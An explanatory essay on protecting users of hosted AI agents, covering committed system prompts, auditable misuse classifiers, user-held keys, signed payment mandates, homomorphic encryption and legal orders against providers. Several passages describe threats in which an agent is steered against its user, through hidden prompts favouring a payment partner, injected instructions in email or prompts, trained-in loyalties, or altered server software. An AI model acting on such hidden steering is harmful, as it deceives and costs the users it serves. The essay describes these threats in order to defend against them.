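Suppose the provider's hidden prompt tells the agent to pay through a partner and not to mention free bank transfers. The provider commits to this prompt, gives it to the model every time and produces a valid proof for every reply. The proof shows that the agent received the committed prompt, but not that the prompt favours the user.

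The commitment still makes it harder to change the prompt secretly. A new prompt produces a new identifier, so a change like the one at xAI in May 2025 would either alter the identifier or make the proofs fail. As with software releases, the user's software should accept only identifiers in a transparency log, so the provider cannot secretly create a separate identifier for one user.

Somebody still has to read the text, as with a prompt whose hash appears in an attestation report. The provider could publish it or open the commitment privately to an auditor, who would confirm that the text matches the identifier and report whether it directs the agent against users' interests. One reading would cover every reply with a valid proof under that identifier. It would not reveal a loyalty trained into the weights, and replies influenced by that loyalty would still have valid proofs.

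Providers have reasons to keep prompts secret. Jin and colleagues treat prompts as proprietary knowledge, which a competitor could copy if the developer had to run the agent in the open. Secrecy also makes safety rules harder to evade, since people who know the exact rules can practise getting around them. These are good reasons to withhold some of the text, but they hardly apply to an instruction to favour a payment partner, which would give a competitor little to copy and would not help anyone misuse the agent. A provider could therefore publish every instruction that affects how the agent spends money or chooses between companies, and have an auditor confirm that the unpublished text contains no others.

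### Misuse checks that outsiders can inspect

To stop people from using their models for cyberattacks and other crimes, providers also use software that reads the user's messages and may block or change the answer. This software can therefore direct the agent. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) proposes running these checks inside the TEE as code that outsiders can audit.

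Every request would pass through a classifier that looks for signs of misuse. A second private system, with its own published rules, would review flagged requests and decide what to do. Attestation would show the user which checks handle their messages and what information leaves the TEE. It would also show the provider or a regulator that nobody had switched the checks off. None of this would require staff to read ordinary conversations.

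Gloria Z points out that showing a program is present does not prove that it runs, and that an operator could start a second, unchecked virtual machine on the same hardware. The second machine is a problem mainly for a regulator who wants to monitor all use, because the user's own software can refuse to connect to a machine with the wrong measurement. Gloria Z also leaves open whether companies can keep their models and other valuable parts secret without making the audit meaningless.

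The classifier raises the same difficulty as the hidden prompt. Publishing it would help attackers, but if it stays secret, users cannot tell whether it flags fraud or every email from a particular law firm.

Public code around a secret classifier can at least limit what the classifier reports. If the code allows only alerts with one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, each alert can carry at most five bits of information ($\log_2 32$), far too little to copy an email. But one bit would be enough to reveal to the provider that the user had heard from that law firm, so someone independent would still need to examine what the classifier flags.

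## Keeping the keys with the user

With most hosted agents, the company that runs the server also holds the keys to the user's memory, mailbox and payment account. Users can take back some of this control with a secret key that exists only on their own devices. They can use it to encrypt the agent's stored memory, to sign permissions that limit what the agent may do, or to encrypt data so that a server can compute on it without decrypting it. A service that offers one of these protections may lack the others, so an agent with encrypted memory could still be free to spend all the money in its user's bank account.

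### Locking the stored memory

Confer is an open-source chatbot by Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal. heise online's *Confer* covered its launch in January 2026. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, the user's own device generates and keeps the key that encrypts stored conversations.

The key comes from a passkey, a login method that replaces the password with a secret on the user's phone or computer. At sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or a code, and the device signs the challenge. An extension to passkeys, called PRF, lets the device compute an encryption key at the same moment. In simplified form,

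$$k = \mathrm{HMAC}(s, x),$$

where $s$ is a secret that belongs to the passkey, $x$ a fixed value from the website and HMAC a hash function that takes a key. The same passkey and the same $x$ always give the same 32 bytes, but nobody can compute $k$ from $x$ alone. The device gives $k$ to the app and never sends it to the server.

A conversation then goes as follows:

1. The user unlocks the passkey and the app computes $k$.
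2. The app downloads the earlier conversations, which the server holds only as ciphertext (encrypted text), and decrypts them on the device.
3. The user writes a message. The app checks the server's attestation, then encrypts the message and the conversation so far to a key inside the server's trusted execution environment (TEE).
4. Software in the TEE decrypts the text, runs the model and returns an encrypted reply.
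5. The app decrypts the reply, encrypts the longer conversation under $k$ and uploads the ciphertext.

Text is readable on the device and, while the model is answering, in the TEE. Someone who tampers with the server's hardware could read what passes through it during the attack, but the stored conversations would stay encrypted. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions* objects that a service that decrypts requests on its server isn't "end-to-end encrypted" in the usual sense. This is correct for the replies, but the term does fit Confer's storage. Clubic makes the same point about Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, which decrypts messages while it answers and then keeps a history that only the user can read.

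As with other attested services, the user has to trust the app. Here the app handles $k$ at every sign-in, so a silent update that sent $k$ to the server would unlock the user's whole history. Web apps are especially hard to check, since the browser may download new code on each visit.

An agent also needs its memory when the user is away. If an invoice arrives at three in the morning, the user may be asleep and unable to unlock the passkey. The user could leave a computer running at home to supply the relevant records, or give the software in the TEE a temporary key. To keep a temporary key from opening everything, the app can encrypt each part of the memory under a separate random key and then encrypt those keys under $k$. The agent could then open the last three months of bills overnight but not ten years of letters. Changing passkeys is also easy, because the app only has to re-encrypt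 a few short keys.

Confer was still running around the end of November 2026, when Clubic recommended it as a practical alternative to slower encrypted systems and said it was nearly as fast as an ordinary chatbot. Early users in the forum thread *Confer* reported that the free tier allowed 20 messages a day and five active chats, and complained that they could sign in only through Google. According to AInauten's *Signal's Creator Is Helping Encrypt Meta AI*, Marlinspike has since agreed to bring Confer's technology to Meta AI, but he gave no technical details or date when he announced the plan.

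### Losing the device

If the phone holding the only copy of the passkey is destroyed, nobody can read the memory again. Most people will want some protection against this, but each kind gives someone or something else a way to unlock the memory.

Apple and Google can copy passkeys to a user's other devices in encrypted form. This is the easiest method, but the user then depends on the company's software and on its recovery procedure for users who lose every device. A recovery code on paper doesn't depend on any company, but anyone who finds it can use it.

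The user can also split the key among people they trust. To divide $k$ into three shares, any two of which are enough, the device picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$f(x) = k + rx \pmod p,$$

where $p$ is a large prime number. It gives $f(1)$ to a sister, $f(2)$ to a friend and $f(3)$ to a lawyer. Two points determine a line, so any two of them can work out $f(0)$, which is $k$. One share alone reveals nothing about it. If each person has a 5% chance of losing their share, and the losses are independent, the user loses the key only 0.7% of the time ($3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3$). But any two of the three could also get together and read the memory without asking.

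Companies often offer an identity check instead. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, says in ASCII.jp's *パスキーの普及で変わる攻撃の入り口* (2026) that attackers have shifted to targeting registration and recovery. A passkey can confirm that the person signing in is the one who registered, but not who that person is. On 1 December the Japanese marketplace Mercari began letting locked-out users prove their identity with a government ID card stored on their phone.

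A check like this can restore an account but not a lost encryption key. The new passkey has a new secret $s$, so it produces a different $k$, which cannot decrypt the old ciphertext. If a provider can return a readable memory to someone who has lost every device and recovery code and shows only a passport, then the provider, or a company working for it, must have kept a way to decrypt the memory. Users can usefully ask about this case before signing up, because a provider that cannot read the memory will have to answer that it would be lost.

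### Signing limited permissions

The user can sign a mandate, a short statement of what the agent may do with the bank account, and have the bank refuse any other request from the agent. This limits the agent's use of the account, which locking its memory does not do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed mandates for purchases by agents.

For the \$80 electricity bill, the mandate could name the electricity company's account as the only payee, set a maximum of \$80.00 including all fees, expire at the end of 15 December and allow a single payment. It would also contain a serial number and the agent's public key. The user reads the mandate and unlocks their own key, and the device signs:

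$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{u}(\text{serial},\ \text{agent's key},\ \text{payee},\ \text{maximum},\ \text{expiry},\ \text{uses}),$$

where $u$ is the user's secret key. When the agent wants to pay, it sends the bank the mandate, the signature $\sigma$ and a payment request signed with its own key. The bank checks both signatures and compares the request with the terms:

| The agent tries to | The bank |
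|---|---|
| Pay \$80 by free bank transfer on 14 December | Pays |
| Pay \$80 through a processor that charges \$2.40 | Refuses, because \$82.40 would leave the account |
| Pay \$80 to an account number from a forged email | Refuses, because the payee is different |
| Pay the bill a second time | Refuses, because the serial number is already used |
| Pay on 16 December | Refuses, because the mandate has expired |

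The bank refuses the payment without needing to know whether the agent attempted it because of a hidden line in the system prompt, an instruction in an email, a preference in its weights or a bug in an unannounced update. It also doesn't rely on the agent to report the fee, because it can see how much money is about to leave the account.

A signed payment mandate limits the agent only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that also knows the user's banking password can ignore the mandate. The user must also see the true terms before signing. If the agent's app displays "\$80 to the electricity company" but passes a different mandate to the signing key, the signature will be valid for the wrong payment. The bank's app or the phone's operating system should therefore display the terms and take the payee from a list the user has saved, so that a forged invoice cannot supply a new account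 number.

A mandate can also guard against silent updates if the TEE releases the agent's secret key only to software with an approved measurement. After such an update, the new version could not sign payment requests or use the old mandates until the user approved the change. Similar permissions can limit what the agent reads. For example, the mail service could accept one that covers only messages from the electricity company for 30 days.

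Signing every bill is tedious, so many users would prefer a standing mandate, such as up to \$100 a month to the electricity company for a year, but the looser terms allow more harm. If the user forgets to forbid fees, the agent can pay the \$2.40 fee every month, for a total of \$28.80 over the year, and each payment will pass the bank's check.

Even a tight mandate doesn't protect the user from bad advice, such as a summary that leaves out a cheaper tariff. If that tariff would cut the monthly bill from \$80 to \$65, a user who keeps signing mandates for \$80 loses \$180 a year, even though every payment carries the user's signature and goes to the right company for the right amount. Mandates suit tasks where the user knows what a good result looks like, and they help least when the user is relying on the agent's judgement.

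### Computing on data that stay encrypted

Confer's server has to decrypt a message to answer it. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a server can compute on the encrypted message and return an encrypted answer that only the user's key can open. Research at IBM showed in 2009 that this was possible.

Current schemes rely on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker has to recover secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. A toy version needs only one secret number, say 7, and arithmetic that keeps the last three digits. To encrypt a digit $m$, the device picks a random $a$ and a small error $e$ and computes

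$$b = 7a + e + 100m \pmod{1000}.$$

The device sends the pair $(a, b)$ to the server. To encrypt 2, it might pick $a = 123$ and $e = 3$, which gives $(123, 64)$. To encrypt 3, it might pick $a = 250$ and $e = -2$, which gives $(250, 48)$. The server can add the pairs and return $(373, 112)$ without knowing the secret number or seeing the 2 and the 3. The device computes $112 - 7 \times 373 = -2499$, which is 501 modulo 1,000, and rounds it to 500, which represents the answer, 5.

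Anyone could guess a single secret number, so real schemes use hundreds or thousands. The errors are a harder problem because they add up along with the messages. If the total error in the toy version reached 50, the device would round to the wrong digit. Multiplication makes errors grow much faster, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every word. FHE schemes therefore include a step called bootstrapping, in which the server uses an encrypted copy of the secret key to turn a ciphertext with a large error into one with a small error.

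The server needs "evaluation keys" for bootstrapping and multiplication, which let it compute on the data but not read it. The user has to generate and send these keys only once (Kun, 2024). In a scheme with small keys, they take about 0.5 GB, and each encrypted integer takes about 25 KB. Other schemes pack 16,000 or more integers into one ciphertext, but their keys can take tens of gigabytes.

#### Bel-0

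In late November 2026, Belfort, a start-up from KU Leuven, opened a three-day public test of Bel-0, a chatbot that runs Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Belfort calls it the first language model to run entirely on encrypted data. It produces 1.7 tokens a second, so a 200-token reply takes about two minutes, and its evaluation keys take up 45 GB.

This is fast for FHE. In January, *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) had reported 33 seconds per token for the similar Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, after 85 seconds to process the prompt. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take nearly two hours. The system could encrypt only the last 128 tokens of the input, which is shorter than many emails.

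Bel-0 still costs more than 600 times as much as a normal model and runs at about a seventieth of the speed, according to Clubic, which cites a report in *WIRED*. It also makes frequent mistakes and loses track of the conversation between questions. When a journalist asked where to have lunch in one part of Brooklyn, it suggested restaurants all over New York.

The preview does not yet keep its users' questions private. Generating a set of keys takes an hour, so all users share one set, which Belfort stores. The company can therefore decrypt every conversation, and it warns people not to enter sensitive data. Giving each user their own keys would solve this, but each user would have to upload 45 GB of keys, which takes two hours at 50 megabits per second. A service with a million users would have to store 45 million GB.

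A user who is content with Llama 3.1 8B can already run it privately on a laptop, because its weights take up about 4 GB at four bits per parameter. FHE would be worth the slowdown for a model that is too large for the user's machine or whose weights the developer will not release. Those models need more computation for each token, so they would run even more slowly under FHE. Belfort plans to design its own chips and hopes to offer a cloud service by 2029 that is more efficient than local AI and just as private.

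FHE also does not show which model produced the answer. A server could run a cheaper model on the encrypted question, and the reply would still decrypt correctly. It could also insert an instruction before the user's text. The January system accepted up to 4,096 tokens of input and encrypted only the last 128, so a system prompt would easily fit in the unencrypted part. The model would follow an instruction such as "Always recommend our payment partner" when processing an encrypted invoice, even though the company could not see the result. To rule out either kind of tampering, the user would need a separate proof of the computation, which would add to the computation FHE already requires.

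### What the new attacks on cryptography affect

LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker's task amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Most practical schemes save space and time by using structured lattices, in which a few numbers generate the whole grid by a repeating pattern.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results that an internal Claude model found. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which for large problems is far less than the exponential time of earlier methods. Such an attack can still be useless at the sizes people use. In an invented example, an old attack takes $2^{0.3n}$ steps for a lattice of size $n$ and a new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$. At $n = 512$ the old attack needs about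 $2^{154}$ steps and the new one needs $2^{729}$. At $n = 16{,}384$ the new attack is faster, needing $2^{2{,}744}$ steps while the old one needs about $2^{4{,}915}$.

The real attack is in a similar position. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers compared it with earlier attacks on two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. At the sizes the standards actually use, it needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are also impractical. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with at least $2^{1000}$ quantum bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

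The three uses of a user-held key depend on different mathematics:

| Use | Typical method | Rests on | Does the lattice attack apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking memory | AES and HMAC | Neither lattices nor curves | No |
| Signing in, signing mandates | ECDSA on the curve P-256 | Elliptic curves | No |
| The same, newer methods | ML-DSA | Structured lattices | In theory |
| | SLH-DSA | Hash functions | No |
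| Computing on encrypted data | BFV, CKKS | Structured lattices | In theory |
| | GSW | Unstructured lattices | No |

The rows on FHE follow an assessment by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. Only the very inefficient schemes escape the attack. FHE also tends to use much larger lattices than ML-KEM. ML-KEM's secret consists of 512 to 1,024 numbers, while a scheme that packs 16,000 integers into a ciphertext needs a lattice at least that large. The panel's comparison was for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it is still unclear how the attack performs at FHE's sizes. Any such attack would still need a quantum computer far beyond today's.

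Backups are also harder to arrange for FHE. The panel recommends combining schemes with different foundations. This is simple for an ordinary connection, because the two sides can agree on one key $K_1$ with elliptic curves and another, $K_2$, with ML-KEM, and use $H(K_1 \,\|\, K_2)$. An attacker then has to break both schemes. But wrapping an FHE ciphertext in a second kind of encryption would stop the server from computing on it. Buterin concludes that the field needs other foundations, at least as a backup.

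According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the American standards agency NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It urges organisations to adopt them faster and plans to retire older methods sooner, but has not set new dates. The lattice papers are therefore no reason for a personal agent to avoid a connection that combines ML-KEM with an older method.

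The older methods have a more pressing problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* explains that further discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic, still unpublished, prompted American agencies to issue a warning on 2 December. The agencies saw no immediate or widespread threat. But Hurst (2026) points out in *Where else does P-256 live?* that the National Security Agency's advice that day left out P-256, the curve behind many passkeys. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys.

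Nobody has published an attack on the P-256 curve, but Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, relays a second-hand report from Schneier that someone has broken it. In CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi sees no sign that the browser makers believe a practical break exists today. Hurst infers from Chrome's choice of target that an attack would be expensive, and argues that a key is more worth attacking the more it signs for and the longer it lasts. By that measure one person's passkey is a poor target, and the keys Intel uses to certify its chips, which also use P-256, are a much better one, because a forged certificate would let a host imitate a genuine TEE without opening a server.

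If P-256 failed, an attacker could sign in as the user and download the encrypted memory, but could not read it, because $k$ comes from HMAC, not from the curve. Forged mandates would do more damage, since the bank would accept them. A bank can prepare by accepting signatures from a second algorithm and keeping its own spending limit on each mandate.

Encrypted messages need protection sooner than signatures do. Someone can record the agent's traffic today and decrypt it once an attack becomes available, so the connection should already use a combined key. A signature only has to hold while people rely on it. The mandate for the electricity bill expires on 15 December, so a forger who breaks the curve in January gains nothing if the bank has stopped accepting new mandates under the old key by then.

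## What courts and governments can still obtain

If the user holds the keys to the agent's memory, the hosting company can read less, so a court can get less from it. But courts and governments can order the company to hand over what it has stored, to keep data it would have deleted, or to change its software to collect more. They can also forbid the company to tell anyone about the order.

The table compares what a provider could hand over under each arrangement, and its last row shows what the user could still notice. The table assumes that the hardware is sound and that the client checks every attestation. The column on user-held keys covers only stored memory, because a server usually has to read a request to answer it.

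| Order | Ordinary hosting | Attested hosting | User-held keys | Local execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over what is stored | Conversations, memory, account records | Account records, but no conversations if the measured software keeps none | Encrypted memory, account records | Nothing, though police can seize the user's computer |
| Keep what would have been deleted | Every later conversation | Nothing readable, unless the software also changes | Encrypted files that the user meant to delete | Nothing |
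| Alter the software | A copy of everything the agent reads | The same, but the measurement changes | The key, if the company also supplies the app | Whatever an update could collect, if the user installs it |
| Keep the order secret | The user notices nothing | A new release appears in the log | The user notices if the company withdraws the feature | The user would probably notice a seizure |

### Warrants for stored conversations

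The first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data became public in October 2025. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that an undercover American agent had been chatting with the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. Investigators had the text but no name, so they asked OpenAI for information about the account behind it, including its other conversations and payment data. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect.

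A company can answer such a warrant only if it can search its users' conversations. A service that keeps no prompts, or encrypts them with keys it doesn't have, could not have found the account. A service that can search might also have to name everyone who asked a certain question. Google received similar demands to identify everyone who had been near a certain place, and these grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

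Pfefferkorn argues that the Stored Communications Act, the American law on electronic messages held by companies, covers prompts and replies, so investigators need a warrant to get them. The FBI used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts to Grok. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

The law is less settled than those policies suggest. Survivors of the February 2026 shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, are suing OpenAI, as is the government of British Columbia. OpenAI wanted the shooter's ChatGPT conversations kept out of the public record, but on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found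 OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding concerns OpenAI's arguments for secrecy in one case, so it does not mean that police can obtain conversations without a warrant. The rest of the complaints are due on the public record on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

Requests from governments are still rare. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data from 84 accounts in response. That is about one account for every ten million of its 800 million weekly users. Including requests for account details and emergency requests, OpenAI received 309, more than four times the 71 it received a year earlier.

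A court can also use what a user typed into a chatbot against them. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held in February 2026 that legal privilege did not protect documents a defendant had made with a public AI tool and later given to a lawyer. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that one factor was the tool's privacy policy, which let the company collect what users typed. A local model has no such policy, but this removes only one reason for the ruling, and a court can still order the user to hand over the local agent's logs.

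### An order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing the company for copyright infringement, argued that this destroyed evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI had not said whether it would do so when Wang (2025) ordered it, on 13 May, to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

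If the bill-paying agent had run on an ordinary ChatGPT account that June, OpenAI would have kept a copy of an invoice even after the user deleted it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September under an agreement between the parties. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

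The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company never stored their prompts and answers, so it had nothing to preserve. Not storing data protects customers better than promising to delete it, but on an ordinary server the company can start recording by changing the settings. A court could order it to do so, and the customer would see no difference. On an attested server whose measurement covers those settings, recording would require a new release.

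The publishers also wanted a sample of chats, and on 5 January 2026 Stein confirmed that OpenAI must hand over 20 million de-identified logs. According to Anderson Kill, a law firm, these date from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude deleted and temporary chats. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 78 million and 10 million de-identified logs. The publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was protecting users' privacy, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

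The first sample is small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, but it could easily include a heavy user's conversations. If OpenAI had drawn it at random from 20 billion logs, someone with 1,000 conversations in that period would have a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). De-identification matters more for an agent's logs than for most. Removing a name and an account number from an electricity bill may not conceal the user's identity if the same log describes their street, employer and doctor.

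### Orders to change the software

In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple did not have the passcode, so the FBI wanted software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing it. At about 80 milliseconds per guess, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 15 minutes. The software was meant to run only on that phone, which would not accept it unless Apple had signed it.

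Apple refused, arguing that the government would ask for the same help with other phones. In March the FBI got into the phone with an outside party's help and dropped its request, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep or build the means to carry out surveillance. Apple received one in January 2025. The dispute over that notice centres on Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the keys to a user's backups on the user's own devices. Computer Weekly reports that a court document described a broader order covering everything Apple's customers store in iCloud. The document used "assumed facts", which let lawyers argue about a secret order without confirming what was in it.

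Apple withdrew the setting in Britain in February 2025. New users could no longer turn it on, and existing users were to get time to turn it off. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, The Record, 2026) concludes that Apple appears to have complied in this way. Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. That can be true even if Apple complied, because once it holds the keys again, it can answer a warrant without a backdoor.

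In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in September the Home Office issued a new notice, which Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* describes as limited to British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first claim in October because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second in July 2026. It argues, among other things, that the Act does not let the government decide which security features a company offers, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear the case in the first half of 2027.

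The British case shows that a government can get around user-held keys without breaking the encryption, because the company can stop offering it. A personal agent provider under a similar notice could tell users to move their agent's memory into ordinary storage by a certain date. Users who encrypt that memory with open-source software on their own computers could keep doing so, even if the provider stopped supporting it.

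### Orders that a company may not disclose

British law bars companies from revealing technical capability notices. The *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), by the British policy research group FIPR, notes that the ban also covers telling the US Congress. Two American legislators later wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but not Congress, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

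The Home Office first asked to keep even the existence of Apple's case secret. Judges Singh and Johnson refused that request in April 2025. In February 2026, Britain's information regulator still allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny that it held information about a notice. The tribunal confirmed the notice on 19 November 2026, more than 21 months after the Washington Post first reported it. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) attributes the ruling largely to press reports that cited government sources. Without the leak, British users would not have known why a security setting had disappeared.

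Secrecy also limits what American companies can report. OpenAI is allowed to report the number of national security requests it receives only as a range. For the second half of 2025 it reported 0 to 249, so readers cannot tell whether it received any.

### An altered version for one user

Suppose a court secretly orders the company that hosts the bill-paying agent to copy one user's mail to an investigator. The service runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), the user's client accepts only software releases listed in a public transparency log, and the routing does not reveal who sent a request.

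The company writes a version of its server software that searches each request for the user's name and copies any request that contains it. If the company runs this version without entering it in the public log, the user's client refuses to connect, and the user sees an outage. If the company does enter it, the client connects, but anyone watching the log can see a new release.

An expert can then look for the code that copies mail, if the company publishes its software promptly. If outsiders must wait up to 90 days for the binary, as they may with Apple's service, a 60-day surveillance order could end before they can examine the software. The company could also disguise the change as a fraud-detection feature and load the list of names later from an encrypted file. An expert might then find the search function without learning which names were on the list.

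Untargeted routing makes it hard to confine the order to one person. Say the service has a million users who each send 20 requests a day, and the company puts the altered version on 1% of its servers. In 30 days those servers would process six million requests, only about six of them from the person named in the order. To copy nearly all of that person's mail, the company would have to run the altered version on nearly every server and search everyone's requests. A judge who would approve surveillance of one suspect might refuse that. But a government can demand access to everyone's data from the start, as Britain apparently did in its first notice to Apple. Untargeted routing also helps little if the agent loads its memory from an account in the user's name.

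A secret order could avoid the log in other ways:

| Who receives the order | What they could do | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Show this user's client a separate log that includes the altered release | Independent witnesses who must sign every version of the log |
| The chip maker | Sign a false report that the altered server is running the approved software | A second root of trust from another company |
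| The client's app store | Send this user an altered app that copies the mail before encrypting it | Comparing the app's hash with other people's copies |

The chip maker would also need help from whoever runs the server or the network, unless it runs them itself. If two companies in different countries must both approve a server, a government may need orders in both countries.

The app store may be the easiest route for an investigator. The store can identify the target's account and, if it signs the apps it delivers, send that account an altered one. The altered app would still check the server's attestation, find the approved release in the log and encrypt the mail correctly, but it would first send the investigator a copy of the mail. The agent's provider might never know. The 2016 order to Apple also called for signed software made for a single device.

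Including the client app in a public log would help only if something other than the app checks the log. The phone's operating system could check it, though the same company may make the operating system and run the store. For a more independent check, the user could build the client from published source or compare its hash with a friend's. If both have version 4.2 and the hashes differ, one of them may have a special copy, unless the store normally adjusts each download.

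Someone who controls the server could also use altered software to make the agent write to a friend of the user and ask where the user was last Friday. Signed payment mandates would stop the altered agent from moving money in ways the user had not approved, and similar limits on outgoing mail would stop it from sending that question.

### Records that encryption does not cover

Suppose the agent's provider can read neither the mail nor the memory. Paying the \$80 electricity bill still leaves records with other companies, and some with the provider itself:

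| Company | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| Agent's provider | The user's name, email address and payment card, and the times when the agent connected |
| Internet provider | The times and amounts of traffic |
| Mail service | The invoice, and when the agent opened it |
| Search service | Questions about cheaper electricity tariffs |
| Bank | The payee, amount and date, and the signed mandate |

Investigators ask for account details more often than for conversations. OpenAI received 224 requests for data such as names, email addresses and payment histories in the second half of 2025, about three times as many as it received for content. It disclosed such details for 307 accounts.

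Even if an agent's traffic to its model is encrypted, the connection times can reveal what the agent is doing. If the mail service's records show ten messages from a divorce lawyer, and the agent connected to its model within a minute of each one, an investigator could guess what the agent was reading. The agent can avoid this by contacting the model at fixed times, such as once an hour, whether or not there is new mail. This works only if the amount of traffic is also the same each time.

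Running the model at home removes the agent's provider from the list, but the other four companies keep their records. An agent may even add to those records, since one told to find a cheaper tariff could run a dozen searches where a person might never have looked. The signed mandate is also stronger evidence than an ordinary payment record, because it proves that someone with the user's key approved those exact terms.

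### The case for access

After the November ruling, a British government spokesperson pointed out that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and argued that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson added that the notice only required Apple to keep an ability it had used to help police for years, and that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, not technology companies.

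Police also warn that encryption hampers investigations of serious crimes, including child sexual abuse. If a company cannot read what people store, any search for images of abuse has to happen on users' devices. Apple proposed this in 2021 and shelved the plan after criticism, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*. The article also describes a 2018 essay in which two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, warned that if police hack devices instead of using lawful access, governments have a reason to keep security flaws secret when they should be getting them fixed.

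Critics of such access reply that a company cannot build an entrance that only honest investigators can use. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* quotes Jurgita Miseviciute of Proton making this argument. A decryption key works for anyone who has it, with or without a warrant, including a thief, a corrupt employee or another government. If a company keeps the means to open ten million agents' memories, one theft could expose all of them.

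The comparison with searching a home is persuasive for an ordinary warrant, such as the one that led investigators to the website administrator. It is less persuasive for a technical capability notice, which is more like requiring every locksmith to keep a copy of every customer's key. A judge may still have to approve each use of a key, but the copies exist before anyone is a suspect. Encryption does hinder investigators, although records held by banks, mail services and search companies partly make up for this.

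A company that cannot read its users' requests may be unable to detect a dangerous user and decide whether to tell the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content. It did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. British Columbia argues that not reporting them was negligent. OpenAI's access to the conversations did not prevent the attack, but it did give the company the chance to report them. Automated misuse checks inside a TEE could give a company that chance even if it cannot read requests, but a court could then order it to add new categories to what the checks report.
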